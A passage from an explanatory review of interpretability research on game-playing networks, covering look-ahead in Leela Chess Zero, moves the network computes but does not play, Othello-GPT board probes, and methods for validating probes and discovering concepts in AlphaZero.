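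They also trained a network of 24 residual blocks with no memory from one move to the next. Its plan developed from block to block, with probes for box pushes improving until about the tenth block and probes for the agent's path until about the sixteenth. Editing the plan could still redirect the agent. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan that influences behaviour in a residual network they had trained. Planning therefore doesn't require extra ticks or recurrence. But all of these networks keep the grid layout and local filters, so the results don't show that planning would appear without them.

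Bush and colleagues also probed an agent with the same architecture on Mini PacMan, a game in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They first probed for the agent approach direction and found little sign of it. They had more success probing for the squares the agent would visit within the next 16 steps, but they could not tell whether the network also stored the direction at each square. The decoded paths often ended at a power pill or an edible ghost, so a fixed limit of 16 steps probably does not match what the agent represents. The positive result is less convincing because they tried different concepts until one worked, and they call these findings very preliminary.

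A network without a built-in grid can also represent goals that take many steps to reach. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on recordings of expert agents in a small grid world. Each expert had to visit coloured squares in a certain order. The transformer learned to predict the expert's next action and observation, but never received the order or any label for the current subgoal.

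The team then trained linear probes to identify which of four subgoals the expert was pursuing. They probed every layer of networks saved at five points between 16,000 and 256,000 training steps, and averaged the results over ten training runs. Accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. Perfect accuracy was impossible because an expert's first few moves often fit several subgoals. The probes' confidence increased as the expert's moves revealed its subgoal.

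In networks trained for more than 100,000 steps, the subgoal became harder to decode near the output, but longer training generally made the networks easier to steer. The researchers added a small linear controller for each subgoal to the middle of the network. When they switched the controllers on in the right order, the network completed longer sequences than any in its training data. Someone who probed only the last layer might have mistakenly concluded that the network was losing information about subgoals.

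These transformers learned by imitating agents that already pursued subgoals, while the Sokoban agents had to learn to plan by trial and error. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

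## Can a chess network hold a good move that it does not play?

A chess network can hold a good move that it does not play, in a limited sense. The network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, sometimes ranks a winning move first in its middle layers and then chooses a losing one. In many of these positions, the network has computed where the winning line leads, and that information still affects its output. But a preference that lasts only a few layers may be an intermediate step in a calculation, so it is weak evidence that the network "knows" the move.

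### Two turns ahead in a single pass

Leela normally combines its network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which picks a move in one pass through 15 layers. They wanted to know whether it has learned to look ahead or relies only on many simple rules of thumb. The network is a transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for a future move at the square where the piece would land.

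The puzzles came from a set of 900,000 on the chess site Lichess. Each has one winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. A puzzle qualified only if Leela gave each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50% and a much weaker network gave none of them more than 10%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability, which favours forced lines. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them the reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the player has sacrificed a piece there.

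The team used activation patching to find out which squares matter. They made a small change to the position, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move. Then they copied one square's activations from a run on the changed position into a run on the original. If the winning move's probability drops, the choice depended on information at that square. They measured this drop in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). At layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, averaged 0.55.

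Information travels between squares through attention heads. Each head has 64 × 64 weights, which set how much information each square takes from every other. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the follow-up's square back to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues set the weight connecting those two squares to zero, and the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, although the network has about 1.5 million such weights. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. The result is weaker outside sacrifices, because the other weights matter more when the first two moves land on different squares.

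The team also trained a probe to predict where the follow-up lands. It gives each square y the score

**z**(y)ᵀ **A** **z**(t)

where **z**(y) stands for the activations at that square, **z**(t) for those at the first move's landing square, and **A** for a matrix of fitted weights. Accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. This probe is more powerful than a linear one because it multiplies the activations of two squares, but the untrained copy's low score means that the probe can't be doing all the work. The 92% applies only to hard, forced puzzles that Leela solves.

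Jenner and colleagues expect their work to inform research and discussion about AI safety rather than to affect society directly. They say it allows no immediate conclusions about language models, but suggest that networks like Leela could be used to study the risks of learned optimization.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the result by finding traces of the player's third and fourth moves in the same network, though probes predicted the fourth with low accuracy. Cruz also selected 609 puzzles in which Leela split its probability between two first moves. Disrupting the follow-up square of one line often raised the probability of the other, which suggests that the network evaluates both lines. Cruz could not determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

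### Reading a move from every layer

Leela solves all of these puzzles. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied how Leela reaches both right and wrong answers. They expanded the study in 2026 and retitled it *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

Their method, the logit lens, comes from research on language models. It requires no labels and no fitted weights. Instead, the researchers feed a middle layer's activations to the network's own policy output and see which move comes out on top. In Leela, each layer updates the activations twice, by the rule

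**z** ← Norm(α**z** + f(**z**))

where f is the layer's own computation (first attention, then a small feed-forward network), α is a constant and Norm rescales the result. To read the policy after layer 6, the researchers set f to zero in every later layer but keep the rescaling. The outcome is the move that the network would choose if the remaining layers contributed nothing.

The network was not trained to have moves read from its intermediate layers, so the readings could have been meaningless. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran a tournament between the policies read from different layers. The policy read from the input alone was rated 351 Elo. The rating rose to 609 after layer 0 (the first layer), 1,117 after layer 11 and 1,670 after layer 13, the second-to-last layer. The full network reached 2,268. The policies read from the middle layers therefore contain information about good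 moves, but most of the rating gain comes after layer 11.

### A winning capture that the last layers reject

In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen, giving check. Stockfish judges every other move to be losing. These are the probabilities at selected stages:

| Stage | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen takes h2 | Queen retreats to c8 | Queen retreats to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
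| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

The winning capture is the most probable move at every layer except the last, and at layer 12 it has almost all the probability. At the last layer, two layers later, the network instead chooses a queen retreat that had almost no probability at any earlier layer. The retreat leaves Black almost five pawns behind, according to Stockfish.

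### How often does this happen, and why?

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the network ranks the right move first at some earlier layer but not at the end. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solves 88.6%. Their other figures imply that about 450 of the 1,140 failures are forgotten puzzles, and that in nearly 700 the right move does not rank first at any layer. They also found forgotten puzzles in the four other Leela networks they checked.

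The team collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles from the Lichess database, using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. Leela had to find the rest of the winning line when given the first move. When the team repeated the look-ahead tests, patching the follow-up's square had a clear effect in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles where they could run the test. Probes predicted the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the f1 puzzle, removing the single attention weight in layer 12 cut the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the look-ahead still raised that probability, but not enough for Leela to play the move.

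The team's explanation is that the last layers apply a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in puzzles that reward a sacrifice. To measure such preferences, they used Stockfish's hand-written concepts. The preference of layer ℓ for a concept c is

Σₘ πₗ(m) · Δcₘ

where πₗ(m) is the layer's probability for move m and Δcₘ is how much the move changes the concept's score. Suppose a layer gives 75% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 25% to one that worsens it by 40. Its preference for king safety is then 15 − 10 = 5. Earlier layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

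To test the explanation, the researchers shifted the activations at layer 13 in a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the best setting, the network solved 519 more puzzles and failed 129 it had solved before. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, and random shifts did much worse.

This supports the explanation but doesn't rule out others. The same push solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so part of its effect is to make the network more aggressive in general, which helps because puzzles are designed to reward aggression. Forgotten puzzles may also be easier to recover because the winning move already ranks near the top. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found the mechanism behind the preference, and they ran the intervention on only one network.

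They did rule out one alternative explanation, that training had taught Leela to avoid these moves. Leela's policy learns to match the results of a tree search, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles to see what the training target would have been. On average, it put 93.1% of its tries on the correct move. Positions like these probably never came up in training, but if they had, the network would have been trained towards the solution. In actual play, the search often still finds the move, although it needs more tries than it would with the policy from layer 13.

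### A passing computation or a held belief?

The f1 puzzle gives reason to doubt that the network held the solution from the start. After layer 0, when the network has hardly begun to process the position, four queen captures share 98% of the probability. One is the winning move, and the other three lose the queen. A crude preference for capturing with the queen would explain the winning move's early lead.

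The jump at layer 12 is harder to dismiss, because the rival captures fall sharply there while the winning one climbs to 88%, in the same layer where the look-ahead head brings information back from the follow-up. To estimate how often look-ahead is responsible, Sandmann and colleagues took forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. Removing the one attention weight displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of them. That is a lower bound, because other heads may carry the same information, but a rule of thumb could have been enough in the remaining cases.

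Hindsight also complicates the interpretation of forgotten puzzles. Later layers often overrule earlier ones, usually for the better, since the rating rises by about 600 points in the last layer. In another puzzle, a queen check that loses the queen leads at layers 9 and 10 with almost 50%, before the network settles on a winning knight sacrifice with 87.5%. Nobody would say that the network secretly believed in the queen check, and a forgotten puzzle looks different only because an outside engine has confirmed that the discarded move was right.

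The network's value output doesn't rate the f1 position as won either. It gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the capture and 99.8% after it. The win is easier to recognise afterwards because the sacrifice has already been made. If the solution were firmly represented across the whole network, the estimate before the capture should have been high too.

The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that, in a substantial share of forgotten puzzles, the network has computed information that favours the winning move, and a small change to its activations is often enough to make it play that move. This claim may be more relevant to concerns about abilities that a system has but doesn't show, because it doesn't require attributing beliefs to the network. Sandmann and colleagues mention this concern and leave open whether similar overrides affect other tasks, such as mathematical reasoning.

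### Go ladders: failures with less behind them

A network can also miss a good move because it never computed the information needed to find it. Ladders in Go are a likely example. In a ladder, one player threatens on every turn to capture a group of stones, and the other keeps extending the group, often across the whole board. Whether the group escapes can depend on a single distant stone.

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) probed two Go networks for terms that appear in written comments on games. Of the four board patterns tested, ladders had by far the lowest AUC. They were harder to decode from the network trained by imitation, which often misplayed them, than from the network trained by reinforcement learning. However, comments are imprecise labels, because a commentator may mention a ladder that nobody has played.

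*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a more direct test. The researchers collected 1,655,000 ladders, half of them ending in escape, from recorded games and trained a new output on a frozen network to predict the result. They connect their findings to earlier evidence that AlphaZero-like programs struggle to recognise ladders fully. The program KataGo avoids this difficulty because its input includes which stones a ladder can capture, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). A successful ladder probe on its network would therefore reveal little about what it had learned.

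### Depth is not training time

"Forgotten" refers only to the order of the network's layers, not to moves that the network once played and later stopped playing. All the readings for a position come from a single pass through one finished network. A lead time, by contrast, compares checkpoints from different stages of training.

A solution that appears at layer 12 and disappears by layer 14 could be left over from a skill that earlier versions of the network showed in play. It could also be the start of a skill that more training would bring out, or part of a gap that stays the same throughout training. The training-target experiment suggests that training on such positions would push the network towards the winning move, but nobody has tried this.

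Reading the layers at successive checkpoints of a single training run could distinguish these possibilities. Sandmann and colleagues compared networks from several generations of training, but those networks also differed in width and depth, so the comparison doesn't show how one network changes as it trains.

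## What does a successful probe prove?

On its own, a successful probe proves only that a simple classifier can predict a concept from a layer's activations, on positions like those in its test set. Researchers usually want to conclude that the agent has the concept and uses it to choose moves. That conclusion depends on four further claims:

- The layer makes the concept easier to predict than the raw position does.
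- Training produced this advantage, and neither random mixing nor the probe's own learning explains it.
- The activations carry information about this concept, and not just about something that tends to accompany it.
- The network's choice of move depends on that information.

The standard baselines (the raw input, an untrained network and a scrambled task) test whether the concept is easier to read from the trained network than from the raw position, and whether training is responsible. We need other evidence to show that the probe has found the right concept and that the agent uses it.

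### Why no layer can add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, describe probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, which is how much one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the value of the concept, R stands for the layer's activations, H(T) is the uncertainty about the concept beforehand, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. If the network computes R from a position S, the data processing inequality states that

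I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

In chess, the left-hand side is easy to work out. Suppose the side to move can capture the opponent's queen in half of the positions, so the uncertainty about this is one bit. The position determines whether the capture is possible, so it contains the full bit. No layer can contain more information about it, however well the network plays.

A probe gives a lower limit on the information a layer contains about T, equal to H(T) minus the probe's average prediction error in bits (its cross-entropy). If H(T) is 1 bit, and hypothetical linear probes have errors of 0.4 bits on layer 10 and 0.9 bits on the raw board, they have extracted at least 0.6 bits from the layer and 0.1 bits from the board. But the board is known to contain the full bit, so the gap between the probes reflects how much information a weighted sum can extract from each source, not how much each source holds.

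### How powerful should the probe be?

Pimentel and colleagues argue, against common practice, that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. They see no difference between a probe that finds a concept in the activations and one that learns to compute it from them.

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how hard it is to estimate this information in practice. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks and kept the best one. They compared BERT, a language model that takes context into account, with simple vectors that ignore it. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as the simple vectors do. But in six of eleven languages, the estimates for BERT were slightly lower, because the probes had too little data to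 extract all of it. They conclude that research should focus on "ease of extraction", which they say nobody has defined properly.

For game-playing agents, this is the more useful question, because a program can already compute the concept from the board. Linear probes are of particular interest because each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so the next layer can extract in one step any information that a linear probe can.

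The penalty that McGrath and colleagues used to keep most of a probe's weights at zero can hide a concept. Their probes for graded concepts minimise

(1/N) Σₙ (**w** · **z**ₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where cₙ is the concept's value in position n and the second term is the penalty (which also includes a small term for b). McGrath and colleagues imagine a network with a grid of activations that lights up at the queen's square whenever the queen can be captured. A full probe would add up all 64 squares. A probe under a strong penalty keeps only the squares where queens are captured most often and misses the rest, although the network has all the information. This may be why many of the concepts that their probes failed to find concern pawns, which are usually spread over more squares than other pieces.

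Pálsson and Björnsson demonstrated a similar failure in a case where they could check what information was present. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it, to reduce a chess position from 768 numbers to 32. After training, it reconstructed positions with 99.7% accuracy, so the 32 numbers must have contained almost all the information about the position. Yet as training continued, a linear probe on those numbers became worse at detecting whether White had a queen. A probe with two hidden layers tracked the trend in the available information much better.

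### A failed probe in Othello

The best-known false negative comes from Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, such as "D3, C5", without the board or the rules, and learned to predict a legal next move. Unlike AlphaZero, it was not trained to win. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate on the full test set was still only 0.02% when the team removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening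 moves from the training data.

The team then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did little better on the trained network than on an untrained one, for which their lowest error rate was 26.7%. Probes with a hidden layer did far better, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed the labels instead of the probe, marking each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was almost perfectly accurate.

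| Study | Labels | Probe | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Black, white, empty | One hidden layer | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Black, white, empty | Linear | 25.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Black, white, empty | One hidden layer | 1.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 0.4% |

The difference arises because a disc's colour is the product of two values the network stored. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t is +1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of m and t can produce their product, so a linear probe could not recover the colour, but a probe with a hidden layer could.

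Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. The rules treat both players alike, so "mine" and "theirs" are more useful for predicting moves than "black" and "white", the categories that seem natural to someone looking at a board. AlphaZero's designers avoided the issue by always presenting the board from the point of view of the side to move.

Later work supports the finding that such networks track the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello games and used a method that needs no labels to recover the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

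When a probe fails, the network may lack the concept, store it nonlinearly or divide up the game differently from the probe's labels. A more powerful probe can help detect nonlinear storage, but recognising that the labels are the problem takes some insight into the game.

### When one concept stands in for another

A probe for "the queen can be captured" can succeed even if the network represents only the queen's distance from its starting square. Testing on new positions won't reveal this if the two properties are correlated there too. A better test set would include safe queens far from their starting square and threatened queens that have never moved.

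Some concepts are hard to separate even in constructed positions. McGrath and colleagues give the example of an absolute pin, in which a queen stands between its own king and, say, an enemy rook that can capture the queen. If a researcher moves the queen out of the rook's reach, the king is in check, so removing one concept from the position introduces another. Deleting the rook avoids the check but changes the material count.

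The same problem arises when researchers start from the network's features instead of their own labels. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) found features in an Othello network that seemed to indicate whether a disc was stable, meaning that no later move could flip it. Discs in corners are always stable, and the researchers' rule for labelling stable discs worked outwards from the corners. They acknowledge that the features may represent edges and corners rather than stability, and that the results varied between random seeds.

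### Does the network use what the probe finds?

Some philosophers argue that a feature must do more than correlate with something to represent it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a stricter standard from recent work. Under this standard, an internal feature represents something only if it helps cause the model's behaviour towards that thing and the model uses it in a way that explains the model's success. Probe scores cannot establish either condition, so researchers have to change the feature and observe the effect.

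In Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues edited the activations **x** in small steps,

**x** ← **x** − α · ∂L/∂**x**

where L is the probe's error relative to a board with one disc flipped and α sets the size of the step. They repeated this until the probe reported the flipped disc. If the network uses its representation of the board, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. The team compared that list with the network's top predictions and counted the moves that were wrongly included or left out. In 1,000 ordinary positions, the average fell from 2.68 errors without an edit to 0.12 with one. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game could produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have seen those boards in training, so it must compute legal moves from its representation of the board at least in part.

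Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the probe's "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02. These edits confirmed that the new labels matched how the network works, which a probe score alone could not do.

But the network doesn't rely only on its representation of the board to choose a move. From about the middle of the game, it often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the complete board right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules are enough when few squares remain empty. Editing the board representation in these positions still reduced errors from 1.988 to 0.112. An intervention can therefore show that a representation contributes to a decision even when other computations also contribute.

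### Concepts that are easy to decode but matter little

Pálsson and Björnsson asked whether probe scores indicate how important a concept is to an agent's play. They studied the small neural network that Stockfish 15.1 uses to evaluate positions. For each of six concepts, they trained a new version of the network on data that excluded positions containing the concept. The engine then played 9,000 games with each restricted network against the regular version.

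| Concept removed from the training data | Loss in playing strength (Elo points) |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept was a decoy, and its effect was within the margin of error. On the regular network, the correlation between a concept's importance and probe accuracy was 0.69 for a linear probe and 0.73 for a probe with hidden layers. Pálsson's doctoral dissertation, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), describes importance and accuracy as "only moderately correlated".

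With six concepts, these correlations are very uncertain. A correlation of 0.69 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of −0.3 to 0.96. A comparison of two concepts is more convincing. Probes decoded the bishop pair and the knight pair about equally well, but the bishop pair was worth more than twice as many Elo points, a difference well outside the margins of error.

The restricted networks provide even stronger evidence that concepts are easy to decode. For the less important concepts, probes were about as accurate on a network that never encountered the concept in training as on the regular one. Such a network still has to keep track of the individual pieces, and a probe can combine them into a concept that the network never needed.

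Accuracy dropped noticeably for the queen and the bishop pair, the two most important concepts. When Pálsson and Björnsson used the drop in accuracy instead of accuracy, the correlation with importance rose to 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for probes with hidden layers. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network did not produce a similar improvement. They recommend comparing with a restricted network when retraining is feasible.

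This measure of importance also has limits. The network undervalued the second bishop when it was trained without examples of the bishop pair, and overvalued the second knight when it was trained without examples of the knight pair. The loss in strength therefore reflects how badly a network misjudges a concept it has no examples of, which isn't quite the same as how much the regular network relies on that concept. The networks also played with Stockfish's deep search, which can make up for some errors in evaluation.

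### Editing the board in a chess transformer

A probe that accurately detects a concept in a model's activations may still be useless for changing it. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested this on a 12-layer transformer they had trained on the moves of 94 million online chess games. They fitted linear probes to identify the piece on each square. To delete a piece, they scaled the probe's weights for that piece and square to a fixed length and subtracted them from the activations.

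In each test, they deleted the piece on the square that the model favoured for its next move, then measured how much of the model's probability fell on moves that would be legal without that piece. The edit raised this share from 41.0% to 88.8%. The probe edit almost always changed the model's top choice, while random vectors of the same length left it unchanged in 98.75% of cases, so the effect came from the edit's direction and not its size.

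The measure is more lenient than the one for Othello. An edit that only made the model less likely to choose the square would also score well, because most of the other moves remain legal. One example is harder to explain this way. After the opening moves 1. e4 d5, the model's preferred move was to capture on d5 with the e4 pawn. Davis and colleagues edited the squares of two black pawns so that the e4 pawn was blocked and had nothing to capture. They did not edit e4 itself, yet the model almost completely stopped choosing that pawn and moved the d2 pawn instead.

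The team also tried edits based on sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number will represent a single recognisable feature. The edits scored barely above the 41.0% baseline. Du and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in Othello, finding that sparse autoencoders gave clearer features than linear probes. But they judged the methods by the patterns the features formed on the board and did not edit anything, so the two studies measured different things.

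### What interventions can settle

An intervention gives the best evidence that an agent uses a concept when the researcher predicts a specific change in the agent's moves, the change occurs, and random edits of the same size do not cause it. The random control is essential because random edits diverted the Sokoban agent in about three out of ten levels. The result still applies only to the positions and checkpoint tested.

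A failed intervention is harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues edited only one layer, the next layer partly restored the original board, so they had to edit several layers in a row. Pálsson and Björnsson cite similar results from language models, where later layers recovered information that researchers had removed. They also cite work in which using a probe to remove a concept left some of it behind and damaged other features the model needed. After an edit, the behaviour may therefore stay the same even though the network uses the concept, or it may change because the edit broke something else.

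McGrath and colleagues worried most that editing AlphaZero's activations might push the network "far off-distribution", into states that it never reaches in play, where its later computations make no sense. This happened to Davis and colleagues' model, which produced nonsense after edits more than ten times their chosen size. Adding two valid states together also apparently produced an invalid one. When the team added the model's own activations from a slightly later point in the same game, only 62.0% of its probability fell on legal moves for the later position and 55.0% for the original one.

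The impossible Othello boards show that a network can behave sensibly even in unfamiliar states. Before researchers interpret a change in an edited network's move, they need to check whether it still plays coherently, for instance by counting illegal moves.

Editing a trained network's activations tests whether that network depends on a concept, but it can produce artificial activations. Removing the concept from the training data avoids this problem, but it tests whether experience with the concept makes an agent stronger.

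### What does a rise between checkpoints prove?

If the positions and the fitting method stay the same, a rise in probe score between checkpoints must come from a change in the network. But several kinds of change can raise the score, and only some of them amount to learning the concept.

The network may have encoded the concept nonlinearly at first and linearly later, in which case the probe only reveals when the encoding became linear. The reverse is also possible. In the autoencoder, linear probe scores fell while the information remained.

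The scale of the activations can also affect a probe's score. If all activations in a layer double, a probe can make the same predictions with weights half as large, which halves the penalty λ Σ|wᵢ|. The probe can then use more activations, and its score may rise even though the network encodes the same information in the same directions. Rescaling the activations before fitting removes this effect, and choosing λ separately for each probe reduces it.

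Probes trained at different checkpoints can also use different activations. One may rely on the queen's distance from home and the next on actual threats to the queen. Their scores then form one rising curve under the same label, although the probes have detected two different things.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, raised this problem for language models. They write that the link between probe scores and what a model acquires in training has "not been independently validated". They compared probe scores with a second measure, based on the gradient of the training loss, which indicates how a small change in the activations would affect the model's error. For each concept, they calculated what share of the squared gradient lies along the directions that the probe uses:

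π = Σ ‖**U**ᵀ**g**‖² / Σ ‖**g**‖²

Here **g** is the gradient for one prediction and **U** contains the probe's directions. Concept Energy is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of π to the share expected for random directions, minus the result for a control task with random labels.

Suppose a probe uses 10 of 1,000 dimensions, so random directions would capture 1% of the squared gradient. If the probe's directions capture 4% and the control's capture 2%, the base-2 logarithms of their ratios to 1% are 2 and 1, and the Concept Energy is the difference, 1. A positive value suggests that the model's error is especially sensitive to the concept's directions at that point in training.

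Wang and colleagues applied this to 12 linguistic concepts at 19 checkpoints of two models. Concept Energy reached its first peak before the steepest rise in the probe score for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. These counts fell to 8 and 7 when they used the highest peak instead of the first, and to 4 in both models when they used the point at which half of the total had accumulated. So the apparent order depends heavily on which point on the Concept Energy curve one uses.

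The probe scores also did not reflect later changes. Early in training, the models' predictions came to resemble word frequencies, then moved away from them, but probes for word frequency remained accurate throughout. In nearly half of the layers and concepts, Concept Energy peaked more than once, often after the probe score had levelled off.

None of this shows that probe scores are misleading about concept acquisition. Concept Energy uses directions taken from the probes, so it isn't a fully independent check on them. Wang and colleagues also stress that it does not measure whether the model uses a concept.

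Their doubt also applies to game-playing agents, since the AlphaZero and Sokoban studies fitted new probes at every checkpoint. The measure would need some adapting, because a language model learns from fixed text, while the targets for AlphaZero's policy come from a search that improves during training. A concept's directions might become important to the loss because the search starts finding better moves, before the network has changed.

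In games, researchers could check more directly when a network starts using a concept. At each checkpoint, they could edit the network's representation of the concept and see whether its move changes as predicted, with random edits as a control. The first success would show that the network had begun to use the concept by that point. Earlier failures would be less conclusive, because each edit would depend on a probe fitted to the same checkpoint, and the edit may fail because the probe is poor even if the network uses the concept.

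## Can concepts be found that nobody thought to test for?

Researchers can find structure in a game-playing network without naming a concept first. In one study, examples chosen this way appeared to help four top grandmasters find AlphaZero's moves. It is much harder to establish what a discovered concept is or whether it is new.

A supervised probe needs labelled positions, so it can find only concepts that someone has thought to label. *Playing Dumb* (2026) covers 172 yes-or-no chess concepts, from control of squares to tactical patterns, but even a list that long is unlikely to include an ability nobody expected. A post on the LessWrong forum, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, cites an argument by the researcher Collin Burns that methods without labels should scale to superhuman systems.

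### Splitting activations into parts

McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt with non-negative matrix factorisation. Imagine a table **Z** with a row for every square of every position and a column for each of the 256 numbers that a layer of AlphaZero stores there. The method looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to **Z**:

**Z** ≈ **W** **F**

Neither table may contain negative numbers. Each row of **F** is a factor, a pattern across the 256 numbers, and **W** records how strongly each factor is present at each square. Because factors can't cancel each other, they tend to behave like separate parts. A researcher then displays a factor on many boards and tries to guess what it responds to.

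The team could interpret several factors, but not most of those from the later layers. Their supervised probes also stopped improving beyond the middle layers, so they concluded that understanding the later layers would require new methods for discovering concepts.

### Where AlphaZero's games differ from human games

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding concepts that nobody thought to test for. *PNAS* published the study in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that should help whoever learns it to solve a task, and they represent it as a direction in the network's activations.

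"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" first checks whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that grandmasters' games lack. The study ran 17,184 positions through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank (the number of independent directions of variation) of the activations for each kind of game.

| Part of the network | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
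| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23 (policy) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

Schut and colleagues treat rank, the number of directions in which a set of positions varies, as an informal proxy for the number of concepts. At layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games vary in about 5% more directions than positions from human games, although they vary in slightly fewer at the input. The proxy is very rough, because an extra direction might reflect unusual arrangements of pieces rather than a new idea. The researchers used it mainly to decide which layers to search.

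One study found complex positions by comparing two versions of AlphaZero from its training history, 75 Elo points apart, and keeping the positions where their policies preferred different moves. These positions probably depend on something AlphaZero learned late. However, this method misses any learning that has not yet changed the policy's first choice.

### Finding a direction without a label

For each selected position, AlphaZero's tree search supplies a best line of play and several inferior ones. Let **z**⁺ₜ be the activations t moves into the best line and **z**⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in an inferior line. The team then looked for the vector **v** that solves this problem:

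minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ for every t

As with the chess probes, keeping the sum of absolute values ‖**v**‖₁ small sets most of the vector's entries to zero. The solution is a simple pattern that is stronger throughout the good line than in the bad one. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. In practice, the difference must exceed a positive margin, because a vector of zeros would satisfy the constraints as written.

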